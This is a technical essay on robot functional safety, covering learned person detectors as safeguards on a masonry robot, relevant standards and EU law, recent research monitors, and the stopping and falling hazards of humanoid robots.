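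Engineers can deal with errors whose size they know. They add the scanner's measurement error to the separation distance, treat any area the scanner can't see as occupied, and regularly measure the real stopping distance with the heaviest block. If dust blocks the scanner, a self-test can detect the problem and stop the robot. These measures don't help when a sensor reports that an area is clear while a person is in it, so the sensor's dangerous failures still have to be rare.

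Frequent stops create a different weakness, because workers may bypass a safeguard that keeps interrupting them. In the cell that Ding and colleagues built, an operator has to confirm each restart by hand. If the mason triggered five stops an hour and each restart took a minute, the robot would lose 40 minutes of an eight-hour shift. If someone switched the safeguard off for five minutes of that shift, the mason would be unprotected about 1% of the time. That is about ten times the 0.1% failure rate of a stop that fails once in 1,000 demands.

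Much of the remedy for tampering is to make the robot stop less often, through calculated distances, better scheduling and a layout that keeps the mason out of its path. A robot that slows early may not have to stop at all. Makers can also make tampering easier to notice. Hartmann and colleagues report that the 2025 edition requires ways to verify the safety settings, such as a checksum, a short number that the software calculates from all the settings. If someone reduces the separation distance, the checksum no longer matches the one in the robot's records. A checksum can't detect a piece of cardboard in front of a scanner, so the supervisor still has to inspect the scanners.

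Stopping the arm suddenly can make the gripper drop the load. The gripper in the earlier example holds a dry block with up to 300 N of friction. If the arm is lowering the 25 kg block at 1.0 m/s and stops in 0.3 seconds, holding the block takes 329 N of friction, so it slips out. A stop in 0.5 seconds takes 295 N, which the gripper can just provide. The gentler stop requires the extra 42 cm of separation.

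The designer has to choose a braking rate that suits the load, then calculate the separation distance from that rate. A controlled stop (category 1) suits a carried block better than cutting the power immediately. If the block hangs from a 1 m cable, its swing after a stop from 1.0 m/s adds 32 cm to the separation distance.

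## When the learned model is the safeguard

The masonry robot's laser scanner makes it stop for a sack of cement or an empty pallet. A camera with a trained person detector could prevent those stops. It might also recognise the mason from a helmet and one shoulder above a stack of blocks, where a scanner at shin height measures only the distance to the stack. Nobody has managed to hand-write rules that recognise people well enough on a cluttered site, so makers who want this ability have to use a learned model.

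The detector's role in safety depends on whether it can overrule the scanner. If it can only add stops to the scanner's, workers are as well protected as before, even when it misses someone, and it needs no performance level. But the robot still stops for every pallet. Manufacturers mostly want to eliminate those stops, which requires letting the detector overrule the scanner. Each missed person then becomes a dangerous failure of the safety function.

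### Why misses come in runs

Suppose the detector checks ten images a second and misses a person in 1% of them. If the misses were independent, the chance of ten in a row would be a negligible 0.01¹⁰, or 10⁻²⁰.

But the causes of a miss usually last longer than a tenth of a second. A mason wears the same dark jacket from one image to the next, crouching to point a joint takes several seconds, and cement dust stays on the lens until someone wipes it off. Suppose instead that 99 of every 100 approaches are easy, with a miss rate of 0.1% per image, and the other is hard, with a miss rate of 90%. The average miss rate is still about 1%.

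| | Every image alike | One approach in 100 is hard |
|---|---|---|
| Images missed on average | 1% | 1% |
| Chance of a second miss right after a first | 1% | 81% |
| First ten images all missed | 10⁻²⁰ | 1 approach in 290 |
| First 20 images all missed | 10⁻⁴⁰ | 1 approach in 820 |

A mason walks 1.6 m in the second it takes to record ten images, slightly more than the loaded robot's separation distance at 1.0 m/s before allowances are added. With five approaches an hour, the robot would fail to detect someone for that long about once every 57 hours. That rate is 17,000 times the upper limit of PL d. Giving the detector 20 images instead of ten cuts the rate by only two thirds and adds another 1.6 m to the separation distance.

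Developers of detectors tend to publish a miss rate per image, which is a poor measure of safety. The useful measure is the share of approaches in which the detector reacts too late, and this depends almost entirely on how common the hard approaches are. To support a claim of PL d at five approaches an hour, a maker would need about 15 million independent approaches without a late reaction.

### Two networks that fail together

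An obvious remedy is to add a second detector and stop the robot if either one reports a person. If both find the same scenes equally hard, but err independently within each scene, the chance that both miss is

*P*(both miss) = *p*² + *σ*²

where *p* is the average miss rate and *σ*² the variance of the miss rate from scene to scene. In the example, *p*² is 0.0001 and *σ*² is 0.0080, so both networks miss the person in 0.81% of images, compared with 1% for a single network. The second network therefore shares 81% of the first one's misses, far more than the 2% that designers may assume for redundant hardware.

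Networks trained on similar pictures are likely to fail in the same situations, because the pictures have the same gaps. If hardly any training image shows a person under a dust sheet, a different network design will not help much.

Detectors that use different sensors can do far better. Suppose the second detector uses radar, which doesn't depend on light but tends to miss people who keep still. If no scene is hard for both detectors, both miss in about one image in 50,000, which is better than if their misses were independent. But if a tenth of the scenes that are hard for the camera are also hard for the radar, such as a mason in a dark jacket kneeling motionless in the shade, the figure rises to one image in 1,200. Nearly all of the remaining risk comes from these shared hard scenes, so engineers should spend their testing time on them.

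### Usage levels and technology classes

The main international guidance on such devices is a technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024). According to the report, mature functional safety standards do not cover AI, and some forbid it. The Bureau of Indian Standards has published an identical edition, *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). Because a technical report is only informative, no manufacturer can claim conformity with it.

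TR 5469 sorts uses of AI by how close they are to the safety function. The examples in the last column apply its levels to the masonry robot.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Masonry robot |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, can make decisions automatically | Person detector that decides whether to stop |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, makes no such decisions | Model that reports when the scanner window looks dirty |
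| B1 | Development tool for a function that can decide automatically | Language model that drafts the stopping rule |
| B2 | Development tool, no automatic decisions | Model that suggests test scenes |
| C | Outside the safety function but affects it indirectly | Learned controller whose errors trigger the stop more often |
| D | Outside, and isolated so that it cannot affect it | Model that counts the blocks left on the pallet |

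The other axis is the technology class. In Class I, engineers can develop and review the AI under existing functional safety standards. In Class II they can't do so fully, but they can identify additional requirements and methods that reduce the risk enough. In Class III they can do neither. A simple linear formula with parameters set by hand can belong to Class I. A deep neural network is more likely to be in Class II or III, even though the software libraries that run it may be in Class I.

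Existing standards are enough for Class I at every level, and for all three classes at level D. At levels A1 to C, the maker needs an "appropriate set of requirements" for Class II in addition to existing standards, while no adequate methods were known for Class III when ISO and IEC published the report.

The person detector is at level A1, so its assessment depends on whether it counts as Class II or III. TR 5469 approaches this question by dividing an AI system into three stages: collecting data, learning from it, and producing outputs. For each stage, engineers define the properties they want, choose methods to achieve them and set criteria for accepting the result. For the masonry robot, they might require that the data include kneeling masons, dust sheets and low sun, that the trained model's results stay stable when the image changes slightly, and that the output arrive within 100 milliseconds.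 If they can justify such a list and its thresholds, they have a case for Class II, though two competent assessors could easily disagree on whether the list is complete.

The scheme has two weaknesses. The entry for Class II uses the same phrase at every level from A1 to C, so a maker can't tell from it how much more evidence a stopping function needs than a dirt warning. And if the learned controller that steers the arm counts as Class III, the scheme offers no accepted way to use it at level C. The designer has to isolate the controller well enough to claim level D, for instance by designing the stop to handle the worst motion and the most frequent demands the controller could produce.

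The classification of levels A1 to C also assumes that all learning ends before the system goes into use, so it does not cover a person detector that keeps learning on site.

### What the recommended architectures can do for a detector

TR 5469 recommends a sound architecture over merely improving the model, and describes three kinds of architecture. These work less well when the model is a detector than when it is a controller.

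The first switches to a simple back-up when a monitor detects a problem with the model's inputs, outputs or internal signals. On the masonry robot, the scanner could take over with its full field whenever the camera image looks unfamiliar. But classifiers often fail silently, giving wrong answers with high confidence, as the report warns. If the monitor recognised nine in ten of the hard approaches, the robot would fail to detect someone for a full second in one approach in 2,900 instead of one in 290. Even the lower rate is 1,700 times the limit for PL d.

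In the second, a supervising function without AI keeps the model's output within safe limits. This arrangement protects the mason from the learned controller, but applying it to a detector leads to a contradiction. The loaded arm needs a separation of 0.59 m before allowances at 0.25 m/s, and 1.57 m at 1.0 m/s. Suppose the scanner guards only the inner 0.59 m, and the detector allows full speed as long as it detects nobody. If the detector misses the mason, the scanner reacts 98 cm too late. The scanner protects the mason regardless of the detector only if it guards the full 1.57 m, and then the detector prevents no stops. TR 5469 describes the general problem that overly simple limits make the learned component behave like the limiter, which removes the benefit of using the component.

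The third measure is redundancy. To keep several models from failing together, TR 5469 suggests using different development teams, labelling rules, training data, processors and sensors, among other things. By the arithmetic above, different sensors should help most and different processors least, because a network that can't recognise a mason will still miss the mason on another processor. The report also allows designers to argue that redundant networks have no common-cause failures if they support this with testing and simulation. That seems optimistic, because a simulation contains only the scenes that someone thought to model, and the misses that the networks share are likely to occur in other scenes.

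Whatever the architecture, the evidence remains statistical. TR 5469 acknowledges that such an evaluation gives a confidence interval for the error rate, not a hard upper bound, and that the interval holds if the test data resemble what the system meets in use. It recommends including rare but serious events more often than they occur in reality. In the example, a random test of 1,000 approaches would contain only about ten hard ones, too few to distinguish a miss rate of 90% from one of 60%. A test with 500 hard approaches could distinguish those rates, but it would not show how often hard approaches occur on a real site.

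### From guidance to requirements

ISO and IEC are turning the guidance into a technical specification, TS 22440. The project's rationale, published by the British standards body BSI, is that existing general functional safety standards do not fully cover AI in safety-critical systems, which makes the technology hard for industry to adopt. The project began as a single document and now has three parts.

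Part 1 will contain the requirements. According to the project entry in *Artificial intelligence*, from the German standards body DIN, it will cover terminology, risk factors, processes, methods and architectures for three situations: AI inside a safety function, a conventional safety function that protects people from an AI-controlled machine, and AI as a tool for developing safety functions. Makers are to use it together with the functional safety standards that already apply to them, so a robot maker would still need ISO 13849-1 or IEC 62061. According to BSI's *New Work Item Proposal*, Part 2 will give guidance on the same subjects. Part 3 will give application examples.

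Comments on the committee draft of Part 3 closed on 11 April 2026, the latest known milestone, according to the project entry for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. National bodies can still ask for substantial changes to a committee draft. A maker designing a learned safeguard now can use the drafts to see what the requirements are likely to be, but can't yet certify a product against them.

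### A neural safety monitor on a production line

*Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (Kim, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a factory trial of a learned safeguard. The researchers work for the South Korean robot maker Neuromeka, and the trial took place at its own plant in Pohang. A two-armed robot with no fence around it inserted and soldered three cables into each electric motor while workers came by to load parts and remove finished motors. In 5 hours and 10 minutes, it produced 108 motors, and 322 of the 324 cable operations succeeded.

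A single laser sensor at the corner of the workstation measured the surroundings in three dimensions. Software divided the space into 5 cm cubes and marked each as empty, robot, tool or obstacle. Ten times a second, a neural network used these cubes and the robot's joint positions to predict which parts of the space were occupied, including parts the sensor could not see. If it predicted that more than 0.1% of the stop zone was occupied, the robot stopped. If only the surrounding slow-down zone was occupied, the robot slowed to 70% of its normal speed.

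Kim and colleagues recorded sensor data during the production of ten motors with workers present, then replayed it with different safeguards. The neural monitor lengthened production by 9%, while a simple rule that stopped the robot for any object within 20 cm of the table lengthened it by 23%. An earlier version with hand-written rules had caused many false alarms in the cluttered workspace.

This network has an easier task than a detector that must tell a mason from a pallet. It learns to disregard the robot, its cables and the motors it holds, and is meant to treat everything else as an obstacle. The robot should therefore stop for an unfamiliar object, whereas with a person detector it would not stop for a mason the detector failed to recognise. This is probably the more promising way to use learning for the masonry robot, although the robot would still stop for pallets.

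The training is less reassuring. In simulation, randomly moving boxes represented people. The real data consisted of less than eight minutes of operation with nobody present, so the correct answer was always "empty". Training on these data reduced false alarms, but the network never learned from a real person and could have become too likely to dismiss real signals. In a stop zone of 3 m³, the 0.1% threshold would correspond to three litres, or 24 of the small cubes, and a hand alone may fill fewer.

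Kim and colleagues report how much time the monitor saved but not how often it missed someone. The operator came to the cell every 12 to 15 minutes, about two dozen times in all. Even if the monitor reacted correctly every time, that would only support the claim that it misses fewer than about one visit in nine.

The robot's low energy gives workers a second layer of protection. At reduced speed, its faster arm reached 0.295 joules, which is below the study's thresholds for the hand (0.49 joules) and chest (1.60 joules) but well above the one for the face (0.11 joules). If the monitor missed someone and the arm kept its normal speed, the energy would be about 0.60 joules, above the hand threshold. These thresholds are for blunt contact, but one of the arms carries a soldering iron. With its heavier block, the masonry robot could move no faster than 0.10 m/s without exceeding 0.295 joules.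 The same miss rate would therefore be much more dangerous beside the wall than at the soldering table.

Kim and colleagues present the monitor as a research prototype, not a certified safety system, and leave certification to later work.

### Two identical channels aimed at PL d

A second system starts from the structure of the safety circuit. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics with an ISO-Compliant Perception-Compute-Control Architecture*, built two identical computing units around an inexpensive processor. Each unit runs a network that finds people in camera images, calculates their distance from the robot and can stop the robot on its own. The units also monitor each other's signals and supply voltage. The aim is to meet PL d and Category 3, in which no single fault disables the stop.

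The language model in the title helped the designers turn the text of ISO 13849-1 into rules that a program can check, and engineers are supposed to verify the result. The model does not control anything while the robot runs. Under TR 5469, this puts the language model at level B1 and the camera network at A1.

Huang and colleagues measured 10,000 processing cycles in three scenes: one worker in clear view, one partly hidden, and several workers at once. The system took 35 to 40 milliseconds on average, and at most 58, to go from camera input to decision. Huang and colleagues treat the longest measured time as the worst case, but 10,000 cycles cover only about six minutes of operation, so the test could easily have missed longer, rarer delays.

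They also caused faults deliberately:

| Fault | Time to detect it | Time to recover |
|---|---|---|
| Neural processor hangs | 2 ms | 0.3 s |
| Supply voltage drops | 38 ms | 40 s |
| Signal from the other unit stops | 52 ms | 40 s |
| Camera fault | 2,010 ms | 1.2 s |

While one unit restarts, the other continues to protect people. The two seconds for a camera fault are meant to avoid false alarms, but a person walks 3.2 m in that time. The design is acceptable only if the other unit still has a good image, and dust could spoil both images.

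All of these faults are in the equipment. When a network fails to recognise a crouching mason, both units are healthy, their signals are normal and they agree. They run the same network, so they will tend to miss the same person. Huang and colleagues did not measure how often this happens. The experiment therefore supports the claim that the hardware can tolerate single faults, but provides little evidence about whether the whole function could reach PL d.

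The engineers' check matters because the rule can give too short a distance. The rule requires at least the maximum relative speed times the processing time, plus a margin, and the paper suggests a margin of one and a half times the braking distance. For the loaded masonry robot at 1.0 m/s, this gives 0.53 m. With the same processing time, the formula for speed and separation monitoring gives 1.20 m, because the mason keeps walking for the half second that the arm needs to stop. The suggested margin leaves out most of that walk. Both units would apply the same short distance, so the second one would not help here either.

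Separate tests on a workstation measured how well other models recognised unusual objects and dangerous behaviour. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, the models averaged 0.68 for objects and 0.75 for behaviour, but scored 0.45 on one set of objects. Huang and colleagues call the work a feasibility study and do not claim that any part of the system is certified.

### What a certificate would have to cover

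There seems to be no public certificate that gives a learned detector a PL or SIL for recognising people. Some 3D cameras are certified, such as SICK's safeVisionary2, which has PL c. It measures distances with light and reacts to any object in its protective field, so its rating does not depend on a network that distinguishes people from objects.

Testers check a conventional scanner by placing objects of a defined size and brightness in its detection field and confirming that it detects every one. The darkest object reflects only about 2% of the light, to represent dark clothing. A learned detector has no equivalent test object, because it might recognise a dummy in one posture and miss a worker in another.

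A certificate for an "AI safety camera" may cover only the processor, the operating system or the development process. Each of these can earn a SIL without anyone assessing how often the network misses a person. Buyers should therefore check that the certificate names the detection function itself, the version of the network, and the conditions of light, distance, posture and clothing for which the rating holds.

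### Machine-learned safety functions in EU law

The EU's Machinery Regulation, 2023/1230, applies from 20 January 2027. For most machines, makers can assess conformity themselves. Part A of Annex I lists products that need an assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation authorised by a member state. The list includes safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches ensuring safety ...". It also includes machines with such systems built in, but the notified body has to assess only those systems.

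Annex III adds technical requirements for control systems that have self-evolving behaviour and work with some autonomy. These systems must not make the machine act outside its defined task and space. The maker must make it possible to record data on safety-related decisions and keep the data for a year, and people must be able to correct the machine at any time. If the masonry robot's controller kept learning on site, these rules would matter to the robot's maker even with a conventional safeguard.

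The Regulation does not define "self-evolving", so makers disagree about whether the term covers a model that stops learning before delivery. One argument for including it is that the recitals justify the strict procedure by features such as opacity and dependence on data. Such a model is as opaque as one that keeps learning, and its behaviour also comes from machine learning, as the wording of Annex I requires.

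The narrower reading of "self-evolving" fits the words better, because the behaviour must evolve by itself and a frozen model does not change until somebody replaces it. Annex III also requires makers to consider how the machine is intended to evolve after they sell it, which makes sense only for learning in use. A model that the maker freezes, tests and ships is therefore most likely not self-evolving. If the maker retrains it every three months, each version is a new frozen model that needs its own assessment. A robot that adjusts its network on site without anyone approving the change is self-evolving. This remains an interpretation until a court or official guidance settles the point, so a careful maker would ask a notified body before relying on it.

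Even on the narrow reading, a frozen detector sometimes needs outside assessment, because Part B of Annex I separately lists protective devices that detect people.

| | Keeps learning in use | Frozen before delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Detector sold separately | Notified body | Notified body, unless harmonised standards cover all relevant requirements |
| Detector that the robot maker builds in | Notified body, for that system only | Maker can assess it alone |

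No harmonised standard yet covers learned person detection, so a company that sells the detector separately will need a notified body whether the network is frozen or keeps learning. A robot maker that builds the same frozen network into its own machine may not need one, although nearby workers face the same risk. The law also applies its strictest procedure to safety functions that keep learning, which have the least technical guidance because the classification in TR 5469 leaves them out.

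The AI Act of 2024 originally used the same boundary. It classed an AI system as high-risk if the system was a safety component of a listed product, such as machinery, that needed third-party assessment. Makers of self-evolving safeguards would have had to comply with both laws. In May 2026 the European Parliament and the Council agreed to amend the Act so that its requirements no longer apply directly to machinery, and the Commission is to add requirements for high-risk AI under the Machinery Regulation instead. Makers avoid a second procedure, but how strict the rules for learned safeguards are will depend on what the Commission writes.

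### Keeping learned models out, or grading them

Some engineers would keep learned models out of safety functions. A scanner has a specification, a test object and a failure rate, and a designer can explain why it stops the robot. With a learned detector, nobody knows how many hard scenes remain. The detector is also likely to fail when the mason is most exposed, crouching at the wall at the height of the moving block. A maker loses little by leaving the final stop to a scanner, since a learned model can still reduce stops by planning around people, as in the box-packing experiment.

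Those who would allow learned detectors as safeguards reply that a scanner's performance level describes only part of the protection it gives. The level covers failures of the device, but does not cover a worker reaching over the wall above the scanner's beam or a foreman switching the scanner off because it keeps stopping the work. In the earlier example, a safeguard that was off for five minutes of each shift left the mason unprotected about 1% of the time. A learned detector might miss one approach in 290 (about 0.35%) but give nobody a reason to switch it off. In that case, banning learned detectors could make the site more dangerous.

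This is a serious argument, but it compares a problem that a supervisor can see and correct with one that nobody has measured. The one-in-290 figure comes from invented numbers, and no real figure has been published for either of the two 2026 systems.

Grading the requirements by the possible injury would be a reasonable compromise, and it suits light robots such as the one in Pohang, where a person the detector missed would probably suffer a bruise. It doesn't yet help much with robots that carry concrete blocks, because the detector in the example exceeds even the limit for PL a, the lowest grade, by a factor of about 170. A maker could narrow that gap with a second sensor of a different kind and a layout that brings the mason near the arm less often. Until someone has counted late reactions over many thousands of approaches on real sites, the masonry robot's detector should be able to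 add stops but not cancel them.

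## Robots that fall when the power is cut

A learned detector that can add stops but not cancel them is safe on the masonry robot because an unnecessary stop only delays the work. The robot stands on wheels and stays in place without power or computation once its brakes close. A two-legged robot needs both to stay standing, so a badly timed stop can make it fall on the person the stop was meant to protect.

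A standing humanoid must constantly correct its balance, like a broom held upright on a palm. If a robot 1.63 m tall leans slightly and nothing corrects it, the lean doubles about every quarter of a second. The balancing software reads the tilt of the body and the angles of the joints many times a second, then shifts the pressure under the feet or makes the robot step. In many recent humanoids, this software is a policy learned by trial and error in simulation. Standing still therefore requires working sensors, a working processor, a charged battery and a policy that can handle the situation.

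Locking the joints does not solve the problem, because the robot may be standing on one foot when the brakes engage. *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025), the report of a study group at the engineers' association IEEE, points out that a humanoid may topple even with every joint braked, and that designers have to assume a locked pose is unstable.

If a humanoid's balancing software develops a fault, cutting the power makes the robot fall, and leaving the power on may not keep it upright. Ding and colleagues call this problem the fail-passive gap, where fail-passive means harmless without power. A mason can safely walk up to a robot arm in a monitored standstill, but a humanoid that is standing still can fall at any time, however long it has been stopped.

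### Stopping in mid-step

Roboticists use the capture point to work out whether a moving robot can stop. This is the place on the ground where the robot has to put its weight in order to come to rest. In the simplest model it lies at

*x*_c = *x* + *v*√(*h*/*g*)

where *x* is the position of the robot's centre of mass, *v* its forward speed, *h* its height above the ground and *g* the acceleration due to gravity. For the 1.63 m robot, with its centre of mass 0.82 m up, the capture point at 1 m/s is 29 cm ahead of the centre of mass. If the toes reach only 12 cm ahead, the robot can't stop on the foot it is standing on and has to take another step. It can stop without a step only from about 0.42 m/s or less.

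Ding and colleagues explain that a robot with both feet on the ground has a broad base and can slow down quickly. If the stop command arrives while one foot is in the air, the robot generally can't freeze and must first put that foot down at the capture point. The minimum stopping time therefore depends on when in the stride the command arrives, and the designer has to calculate the separation distance from the longest of these minimum times. Braking harder doesn't help, because an abrupt halt can push the body further off balance than the software can correct.

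The robot also needs a safe place to step. Beside a half-built wall, the capture point might be on a loose block, a mortar tub or the mason's foot.

### What a load changes

Prather and Keller give the average height and weight of current humanoids as 163 cm and 66 kg. Suppose a robot of that size were strong enough to hold the 25 kg block 40 cm in front of its body and 1.2 m above the ground. The combined centre of mass would be 11 cm further forward and 11 cm higher than the robot's own.

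| | Distance from centre of mass to toes | Fastest stop without a step |
|---|---|---|
| No load | 12 cm | 0.42 m/s |
| 25 kg block, body upright | 1 cm | 0.03 m/s |
| 25 kg block, body leaning back | 12 cm | 0.39 m/s |

Leaning back restores most of the margin, but only while the robot holds the block. If the block slips, the robot's centre of mass is suddenly 11 cm behind the middle of its feet, and the robot is close to falling backwards. A dropped block can therefore cause a legged robot to fall, whereas dropping and tipping are mostly separate hazards on the wheeled robot.

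The energy of a fall can be estimated by treating the robot as a uniform rod that pivots at its feet. The 66 kg robot loses about 530 joules of potential energy between standing and lying flat, and the block, held at 1.2 m, loses another 290. The total of 820 joules is more than twice the energy of the same block dropped from 1.5 m. The block reaches the ground at about 5 m/s, ten times the 0.47 m/s limit that the contact formula gives for a mason's back. The robot and block, which together weigh 890 N, may then lie on the person. Even half of that weight on the chest would be three times the clamping limit.

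From a lean of five degrees, the robot takes about 1.2 seconds to fall. Someone watching it could step aside, but the mason is usually looking at the trowel. The formula for speed and separation monitoring doesn't account for a fall after the robot stops, because it covers only the robot's travel up to that point. To protect people from such a fall, the designer has to keep them away by at least the robot's height plus the distance it might stumble.

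### The Siemens feasibility study

Ding and colleagues tested how well the classical methods work on a real humanoid, a small Unitree G1 about 1.3 m tall and weighing about 35 kg. In a cell of 3 by 1.5 m, the robot walked between two stations along a conveyor, picked up a one-inch cube and put it down again. The conveyor closed off most of the cell, and a light curtain guarded the open side.

If someone interrupted the light curtain or pressed the emergency stop, a safety controller sent a stop command over a radio link designed for safety signals. An ordinary Linux computer on the robot received the command and triggered the walking software to bring the robot to a balanced halt. Engineers can evaluate this chain by established methods up to the point where the command leaves the safety controller. The computer that receives the command is not safety-rated, and the cell relies on the walking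 software, which has no PFHd, instead of contactors that cut the power. Ding and colleagues therefore claim no performance level for the complete stop. They tentatively liken the halt to a category 1 stop, though category 2 seems closer because the power has to stay on.

A walking person covers 1.76 m in the reported worst-case response time of about 1.1 seconds, which is more than the length of the cell's shorter side. The light curtain would have to stand well outside the cell unless the robot kept to the far end.

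To test a loss of communication, the researchers switched off the radio's access point, disconnected its antenna, unplugged its wired connection and stopped the safety controller, three times each. The robot came to a balanced standstill within 1.3 seconds in all 12 trials.

This result is useful but narrow. With 12 successes in 12 trials, the true share of stops that end in a fall could be as high as 22%, at 95% confidence. The cube weighed almost nothing, so the trials provide no evidence about a robot carrying a load. They also interrupted only the link to the robot, which left it able to balance. A frozen processor, a failed tilt sensor or an overloaded motor would have been a harder test. Ding and colleagues also planned trials in which people entered the cell while the robot walked or handled the cube. However, they report outcomes only for communication loss and leave the stopping-distance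 curve and reliability figures to a later study.

Until someone can certify the robot's own reaction, one suggestion is to limit its walking speed and how often it has to stop, and to add physical protection against falls.

### Predicting whether a stop is still possible

A robot could try to avoid any states from which it cannot stop safely. Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, trained a neural network to distinguish these states from those that allow a safe stop. The work comes from Carnegie Mellon University and Siemens, and three of its researchers also worked on the feasibility study.

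The network estimates the chance that one fixed stopping routine will safely bring a G1 to an upright stance with its arms in a set posture. Sun and colleagues recorded the robot's state at many moments while it took an object from a conveyor cart, carried it to another place and released it. They then recreated each state in a simulator, triggered the stopping routine and recorded whether the robot reached the final stance without falling or hitting anything. They trained the network on these results. In later rounds, they sampled more densely where the network had made its largest errors.

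With 7,339 simulated examples, this network recognised 87.9% of the unsafe states. Ordinary sampling with about as many examples reached 78.3%, and needed 12,564 examples to reach 89.2%. A separate test of the alarm threshold shows what greater caution costs:

| Threshold | Unsafe states recognised | Safe states recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 99.4% | 62.1% |
| Middle | 94.1% | 93.6% |
| Lenient | 81.5% | 98.9% |

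At the strict setting, 38% of the safe states would trigger an unnecessary stop. On five new runs with the real robot, the network recognised 94.1% of unsafe states and 70.0% of safe ones. The correct answers for these runs still came from simulated stops, so the test measures how well the network agrees with the simulator on real starting positions, not whether the real robot would have stopped safely.

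Most of the unsafe cases involved an arm hitting something while the legs stood still, so the figures are less useful for judging falls than they may appear. When the researchers raised the ground friction in the simulator, recognition of unsafe states dropped from 88.8% to 74.7%. A foot that grips instead of slipping a little can make the robot trip over the foot's edge. Friction varies across a building site, for example between mud and dry concrete.

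Recognising over 99% of unsafe states does not achieve the risk reduction required for SIL 2 in a working robot, although Sun and colleagues argue that it does. IEC 61508 allows a SIL 2 function to fail up to once in 100 demands only if demands come no more than once a year. If the robot entered an unsafe state once an hour, missing 0.62% of those states would mean 0.0062 misses an hour, 6,200 times the SIL 2 limit for functions in frequent use. The network's output is also an estimate learned from examples, and nothing bounds its error in a state unlike them. Ding and colleagues likewise say that such a monitor can reduce the risk but does not supply a certifiable failure rate.

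A monitor also does not determine what the robot should do once it can no longer stop safely. *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (Long, Abbeel and colleagues, 2026) describes one approach, in which two networks assess the robot's state 50 times a second. If both have approved the last five readings, a learned policy tries to stop the robot upright. Otherwise the motors switch to damping, in which they only resist movement, and the robot sinks or falls to the ground.

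The stopping policy succeeded in 96.4% of 179,650 simulated stops that started from postures taken from recordings of human movement. It became unreliable at about 2 to 3 m/s. In a separate set of 16,161 stops from ordinary walking, 797 would end in a fall, and the two networks wrongly approved 31 of those.

But they also rejected 1,491 stops that would have succeeded. If every rejected stop leads to a fall, the robot falls 2,288 times, compared with 797 if it always tries to stay upright. The damped falls are presumably gentler, but a policy that nearly triples the number of falls is hardly an improvement for a mason within range. The trade-off makes more sense in an empty cell, where the main concern is damage to the robot.

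Tests on a real G1 were less encouraging. The hardest of five movements ended in a fall in 28 of 30 attempts, as the networks had predicted, while the three easiest failed one to three times in 30. However, Long and colleagues inferred the falls from the networks' own output instead of recording the robot's posture, so these results are weak evidence of the networks' accuracy. They also found that leaving arm-joint data out of the networks' input improved predictions for unfamiliar movements. The networks would probably need that data for a robot holding a concrete block, because the position of the arms determines how far the block pulls the robot forward.

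### ISO 25785-1 and the IEEE study group

The standards for other robots don't fully cover robots that fall when the power is cut. According to the proposal for a new standard, as summarised by the British manufacturing trade association MTA, ISO 3691-4 on driverless trucks excludes balancing robots, ISO 10218 doesn't address the risks of mobility, and ISO 13482 doesn't cover industrial workplaces.

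ISO is filling the gap with ISO 25785-1, which covers industrial mobile robots with "actively controlled stability", meaning that they need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. These robots may have two legs, four legs or balancing wheels. "Industrial" refers to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access.

The draft excludes robots that a person steers entirely, such as by remote control, and robots that people ride or wear. A remotely controlled humanoid falls just as hard, so exclusion from the standard doesn't mean lower risk. The draft also leaves out hazards from extreme climates, underground use, explosive dust and inherently dangerous loads, such as molten metal. Concrete blocks are not among its examples of such loads. However, Part 1 covers only the robot. A later Part 2 will cover its integration into a particular application, so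 the hazards of a particular load may not be addressed until then.

In June 2026 the document was a committee draft, and ISO had opened consultation on it. Carole Franklin of the industry association A3 said in ZDNet Korea's *휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다* (2026) that more than 120 experts from 17 countries were involved and that publication was planned for about May 2028. DIN lists the project as a future European standard too.

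A draft Chinese government plan calls for the country to have its own set of at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots by 2028, including some on safety, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026). The government also wants humanoids in regular use in representative settings by the end of 2026, well before either set of standards is due.

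Prather and Keller's study group identified stability as the main obstacle to safe use. The only robot safety standard it found that does not exclude legged machines is the US standard R15.08-1, for industrial mobile robots. But R15.08-1 covers only tipping caused by a load that is too heavy or too far out, a risk that fits the wheeled masonry robot much better than a humanoid. The group found no standard test of whether a robot can keep or recover its balance.

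It also questioned whether PL and SIL are enough for balancing. A contactor's failures can be expressed as a rate per hour, but whether a robot recovers from a stumble depends on the ground, the push and the load. The group considers a success rate under stated conditions more suitable, and wants test methods that standards committees can use to derive minimum values. The success rate would still have to be very high, because a humanoid that stops five times an hour and stays upright in 99.9% of stops falls once every 200 hours on average.

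### Fences, kneeling, wheels and lighter bodies

Makers can prevent the fall, make it less harmful or keep people away from it.

| Remedy | Benefit | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| Fenced work | Nobody is within range of a fall | Someone has to enter to clear faults |
| Controlled sitting or kneeling | The final pose can hold without power | Getting there takes power, control and free ground |
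| Wheeled base | Stands without computing | Can tip under a load and can't climb stairs |
| Lighter body | Less energy in a fall | Can carry less |

Fenced work is the most dependable of these today. Tech Briefs (2025) reports that Agility Robotics showed its humanoid Digit moving totes in a confined area at a trade fair in May 2025. Its chief product officer, Melonee Wise, said there that no humanoid was yet "cooperatively safe", meaning able to share a space with people without handling the same objects. Her statement is somewhat more credible because her company sells humanoids. A fence does not protect a worker who goes inside it to clear a jam, so the robot should sit or kneel before the gate unlocks.

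In Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision*, Nathan Bivans argues for a controlled descent instead of a power cut, and for slowing or rerouting the robot before it has to stop. He is chief technology officer of FORT Robotics, which sells safety controls, and he gives no test results. The idea is sound for planned stops and for faults that leave the balancing software intact, but it is less useful when that software has failed. A simple back-up can then make the joints resist movement, and some motor drives can do this without a computer by connecting the motor's windings together. The resistance slows the collapse but doesn't control where the robot lands.

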